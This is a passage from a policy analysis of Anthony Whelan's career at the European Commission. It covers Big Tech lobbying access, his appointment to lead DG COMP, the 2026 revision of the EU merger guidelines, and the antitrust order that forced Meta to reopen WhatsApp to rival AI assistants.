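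Meta declared 41 lobbyists, most of them part-time, and EU lobbying costs of between €9 million and €10 million for 2023. *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* (Kergueno, 2022) counted 84 meetings between von der Leyen and companies, against 17 with non-governmental organisations. The gap has since widened for the cabinets as a whole, according to *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (The Good Lobby, 2026). Companies had 40 per cent of cabinet members' meetings in 2025 and trade associations had 29 per cent, while the share of non-governmental organisations fell from 22 per cent in von der Leyen's first term to 16 per cent.

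The same argument came up over the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission says 13 independent experts wrote the code with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including small companies, academics, AI safety experts and civil society organisations. This answers the charge that others were shut out, but not the charge that the biggest developers had better access than the rest, because a thousand people can comment on a draft while a few discuss it with the experts writing it.

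Campaigners have good evidence that access is unequal. It is much harder to show that a particular meeting changed the law, as Gorwa and colleagues warned about the DSA. That would require knowing what the company asked for, whether the official already agreed, and what he then did about the request. None of this information is in the public record for Whelan.

His meeting with Meta on 30 November 2023 is the most suggestive of the 18, because it took place eight days before the deal on general-purpose models. That deal imposed binding duties on developers, which much of the industry had resisted. It also partially exempted open-source models, which suited Meta because it gave its models away. The outcome doesn't show whether Meta persuaded Whelan, and he may have had little to do with it, since Parliament and the national governments did the final bargaining.

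## Running EU competition policy, 2025–2026

In September 2025 Whelan left von der Leyen's cabinet to become Deputy Director-General for State aid at DG COMP, the Commission's competition department. He held the post for seven months, and the law firm Freshfields said afterwards that he had yet to express any views on State aid.

DG COMP had no permanent head for about eight months after Olivier Guersent retired in August 2025, following a 33-year career. Linsey McCallum, the deputy in charge of antitrust, was acting head when the Commission chose Whelan on 13 April 2026. She told staff that his appointment took immediate effect, according to the Irish Examiner's *Clare man chosen to lead European Commission's new elite competition watchdog unit*. The Commission did not name Whelan's successor for State aid, Karl Soukup, until 30 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU appoints leaders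 for financial stability, competition, digital services overhaul* (2026).

In a statement quoted by the Law Society of Ireland, the Commission said that Whelan's wide experience helped him understand "how competition policy supports the union's strategic objectives". Much of the argument about his appointment is over whether competition policy should support such objectives.

### What the Director-General decides

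Whelan runs the investigations, but other people take the biggest decisions. If two large telecoms companies want to merge, they usually talk to DG COMP for months before they formally notify the deal. Whelan's officials question customers and rivals to find out what worries them, discuss with the companies what they might sell or promise to get approval, and then draft a decision. Teresa Ribera, the Spanish politician who succeeded Vestager as competition commissioner, can approve the merger after a first review or open an in-depth investigation. Only the commissioners together can block it. Whelan himself signs the clearances for deals that plainly raise no problem.

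Antitrust cases follow a similar path. Officials collect the evidence, Ribera approves the formal charges, and the commissioners adopt any fine. DG COMP shares enforcement of the DMA with DG CONNECT.

A Director-General has most influence before a case reaches the commissioners. He can put more people on it, speed it up or slow it down, and recommend a fine or a settlement. Ribera and her colleagues can overrule him, but they may have to defend the result in court with the evidence his officials gathered.

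### Von der Leyen's candidate

Freshfields reported that people saw Whelan as von der Leyen's preferred candidate. Marco Colino called his appointment a triumph for the President's vision of antitrust policy. Neither gives a source, but the claim is easy to believe because Whelan had worked closely with von der Leyen for almost six years.

Some lawyers considered this closeness an advantage. In *The digital policy expert poised to lead DG Competition*, a blog post from the law firm Linklaters, Kemp, Batohi and colleagues wrote that his selection "sends a clear signal" about what von der Leyen expects of the department. They praised his knowledge of her priorities and expected him to help make competition policy serve wider European goals. They also warned that Europe would gain nothing from politicised antitrust cases. Critics fear the closeness because an official who knows exactly what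 the President wants is well placed to deliver it.

Ribera touched on the same problem when she welcomed Whelan, saying his professionalism would be essential to "objectivity, independence and equal treatment for all companies". The department, she added, had to stay free of "distorting pressures", according to PYMNTS's *EU Names New Competition Chief Amid Rising Big Tech Scrutiny* (2026). She didn't say whose pressures she meant, but the American government was an obvious candidate. Ten days earlier, Hirst and Crofts (2026), in *EU antitrust chief uses US visit to warn against power politics*, had described her as determined to apply the EU's technology rules to American companies, while a senior US enforcer called those rules discriminatory.

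In *Ireland's Whelan Must Prove EU Competition Law Still Has Credibility*, Mark Dempsey (2026) of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free speech, worried about pressure from both sides of the Atlantic. He asked whether Whelan would enforce the law rigorously or give in to the United States, and urged him to protect DG COMP from corporate and political lobbying. He also criticised Whelan's record, pointing out that the Commission let Google buy the advertising company DoubleClick while Whelan worked for Kroes. The approval came in March 2008, the month Whelan became her head of cabinet, but Dempsey doesn't say what Whelan advised. He also dates Whelan's time in the cabinet from 2004 to 2014, which overstates it by several years.

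Eoin Drea was more favourable, crediting the appointment to Whelan's expertise more than to any strategy of the Irish government in the Martens Centre's *Ireland finally wins 'Euro contest' as Anthony Whelan lands top job* (2026). The Irish Times had reported that the government was worried about losing influence in Brussels as many Irish officials neared retirement. Drea was therefore discussing the Irish government's role, and his view doesn't settle whether Whelan will be independent of von der Leyen.

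On the day of his appointment, Whelan said that investigations of American technology companies would move forward, but that regulation should aim to improve markets and not just produce fines, according to Crofts and Hirst (2026), in *EU's Whelan says M&A approach to reflect market impact of geopolitics*. He promised companies more "openness" and "clarity" in merger reviews and warned against "crisis cartels", in which competitors respond to an economic shock by colluding. The Financial Times described him that day as holding the line despite pressure from Trump, in a headline listed in WorldBrief's *New EU competition official to hold line on Big Tech* (2026).

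His remark about fines probably explains why, as Marco Colino reports, Brussels law firms greeted him with relief and expected settlements rather than sanctions. Freshfields also thought he was open to negotiated solutions. Settlements need not mean weak enforcement. Dempsey calculates that the €2.95 billion the EU fined Google over its advertising business was only 0.85 per cent of its parent company's revenue in 2025, and a company can pay such a sum without changing much. A settlement that opened up a market would do more for Google's rivals. But this approach works only if the threat of a fine is credible, because a company that doesn't expect one has little reason to offer a good settlement.

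### The new merger guidelines

The first big policy change of Whelan's term, a revision of the Commission's merger guidelines, was already well under way when he took over. EU law lets the Commission block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, and the guidelines explain how it judges this. The existing ones dated from 2004 for mergers between competitors and from 2008 for other mergers, such as a manufacturer's purchase of a supplier.

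Telecoms operators led a campaign to loosen the EU's merger rules. They wanted regulators to consider what larger companies could do for innovation and sustainability, as well as the effect on prices, according to the Irish Examiner. Germany and France also pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). Both had lobbied for a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the Commission blocked in 2019. Supporters had hoped the merger would create a "European champion" that could compete with China.

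The Commission published its draft on 30 April 2026, 17 days after appointing Whelan. It had been consulting since May 2025, so he would have had little time to change the text as Director-General, though he may have worked on the subject earlier as von der Leyen's adviser.

The draft dealt at length with efficiencies, the benefits that companies say a merger will bring. Paperjam's *Fusions* gives the example of two European manufacturers that want to make a cheaper battery but can't pay for it separately. If they merge, their customers will have one fewer supplier to choose from and may face higher prices, but may also get the cheaper battery. Companies could already make this argument under the old guidelines, but they had to show that customers would benefit, that the benefit required the merger, and that the Commission could verify it. The Commission rarely accepted such claims, according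 to the law firm Weil's *Scale on Up*.

The draft kept this test but put more emphasis on efficiencies, according to another law firm, Ashurst. Companies could present a "theory of benefit", explaining how their merger would help customers, to set against the Commission's theory of how it would harm them. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* explains that the draft covered both direct efficiencies, such as lower costs, and dynamic ones, which make the merged company more able or willing to invest and innovate. Companies should raise these arguments early, ideally before formally notifying the deal.

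The other main changes concerned innovation and resilience:

- The Commission gave its first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival to shut down a product it is still developing.
- An "innovation shield" would protect unproblematic mergers involving small innovative companies or research projects.
- The Commission could count resilience and sustainability as benefits. A merged company might, for instance, keep a European factory open that customers could turn to if imports stopped.

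The draft loosened some rules, but its guidance on killer acquisitions gives the Commission more reason to intervene. Most companies would notice little difference. Over the previous ten years the Commission approved mergers in more than 99 per cent of its decisions, and about 95 per cent of those approvals came without conditions, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*. The reform matters mainly for the few large deals that the Commission might block or allow only on conditions.

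Von der Leyen presented the draft merger guidelines as an ambitious way to build "Europe's next champions", and the Commission called them the most significant reform of merger control in two decades. Whelan was more restrained, telling a conference in Brussels in June that the draft guidelines "do not make anything possible that was not previously possible", according to MLex (2026). In his account, they gave companies a clearer view of how to argue for a merger.

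Legally he was right, because guidelines can't change the law they interpret. Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026) reported that Ribera had also said the regulation would stay the same, although "we evolve in the way we read it". But a change of reading can matter a great deal. If the Commission used to reject nearly every efficiency claim and now accepts some, it will approve mergers it would once have blocked under the same test.

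In early September, Whelan said officials would clarify the draft further, including on how greater environmental resilience could help a merger win approval, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. He also said political goals such as economic security and innovation could inform competition policy only to the extent that they benefited consumers and other customers, according to Hirst (2026), in *Resilience, innovation benefits must flow to consumers, says EU's Whelan*.

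Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, worried that adding such goals could threaten the main one, free and competitive markets. His French counterparts raised a related concern in the closing speech at the two authorities' meeting in Bonn that November, warning against expecting competition authorities to settle trade-offs that only elected politicians can decide (Autorité de la concurrence, *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence*, 2026). Ribera had said much the same in Berlin in March, when she said that political priorities and trade-offs were for parliaments to decide, according to DG COMP's newsroom.

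Whelan's condition answers part of Mundt's objection. It rules out approving a merger merely because it would create a large European company or because a government wants one. The condition works less well for resilience, because protection against a shortage that may never come is harder to value than a lower price, and customers may have to pay more every year to get it. Officials who want to approve a merger would find it easier to overstate this benefit than a cut in production costs.

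The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December 2026. They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026). They keep the innovation shield, the guidance on killer acquisitions and the references to resilience and sustainability. They also explain when a national government may intervene in a merger that doesn't harm competition, to protect a legitimate public interest.

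Von der Leyen again spoke of companies becoming world leaders. Ribera said that promises were not enough and that benefits had to be verifiable and reach consumers in Europe, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026). She also warned that the reform was no "blank cheque" for monopolies or oligopolies, as El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) reported. Her position matches the one Whelan took in September, but it is also close to the old test for efficiencies, so the match doesn't show that he persuaded her.

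### AI assistants on WhatsApp

Whelan's department also handled a dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp in his first months. Companies could exchange messages with customers through the WhatsApp for Business API, a software connection that AI developers also used to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants from the API, leaving its own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

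The Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta in December 2025 and sent the company formal objections in February 2026. On 4 March Meta let its AI rivals back onto WhatsApp, but for a fee. The Commission considered the fee as bad as the earlier ban, and in April it told Meta it intended to order the company to restore access. It issued the order on 9 June, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026).

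The order was an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it finishes an investigation. It must show that a company appears to have broken the law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission reasoned that Meta appeared to have dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023, and that it had let AI developers use the connection it built for other companies, then shut them out. It also reasoned that small developers could still challenge large ones because the market for assistants was growing, but only if they could reach users, and that WhatsApp was an important way to do so. If Meta AI won those users first, a ruling some years later might come too late for its rivals.

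The dispute resembles the Microsoft case, but the Commission probably has an easier argument this time because it may not have to prove that access to WhatsApp is indispensable. That would be hard to prove, since an AI developer can also reach people through its own app or website. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that this requirement doesn't apply when a company built a platform for others to use as well as itself. The Commission describes WhatsApp's connection as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", which closely fits that ruling.

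Meta had five working days to restore access on the old terms, free of charge. The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision on whether Meta broke the law. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) described the order as a sign that the EU wanted to intervene early in the market for AI agents. Ribera described the wider aim in a speech at Fordham University in New York on 17 September, saying that since taking office she had tried "to stop big tech players from leveraging their dominance of the past into AI".

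Whelan had been Director-General for eight weeks when the Commission issued the order. The investigation began before he took charge, while he was responsible for State aid, and Ribera spoke for the Commission when it announced the result. Still, his department prepared a tough order against a company he had met at least five times as von der Leyen's adviser, which counts a little against the prediction that he would prefer to settle.

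### Google and the Digital Markets Act

Enforcement of the DMA had gone more slowly. In March 2025 the Commission told Google that the company appeared to be favouring its own services in search results and preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. In April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. When Whelan took over a year later, Freshfields expected several important DMA decisions within months.

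The Irish Examiner listed three further Google cases that Ribera was due to decide. One was a DMA case about Google's spam policy, which news publishers say pushes their pages down the search results. The other two were ordinary antitrust cases. One concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above search results. The other was the advertising case in which the Commission had already fined Google €2.95 billion. In May the Commission had yet to decide whether to make Google sell part of its advertising business, according to Dempsey.

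Dempsey also cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the Commission had put DMA fines against Google on hold at von der Leyen's behest. If true, this would be the clearest example of the political pressure that Whelan's critics fear. But Dempsey offers no further evidence and doesn't say whether the intervention came before or after Whelan's appointment. The alleged intervention also came at a stage when a Director-General has little power, because the President controls the commissioners' agenda.
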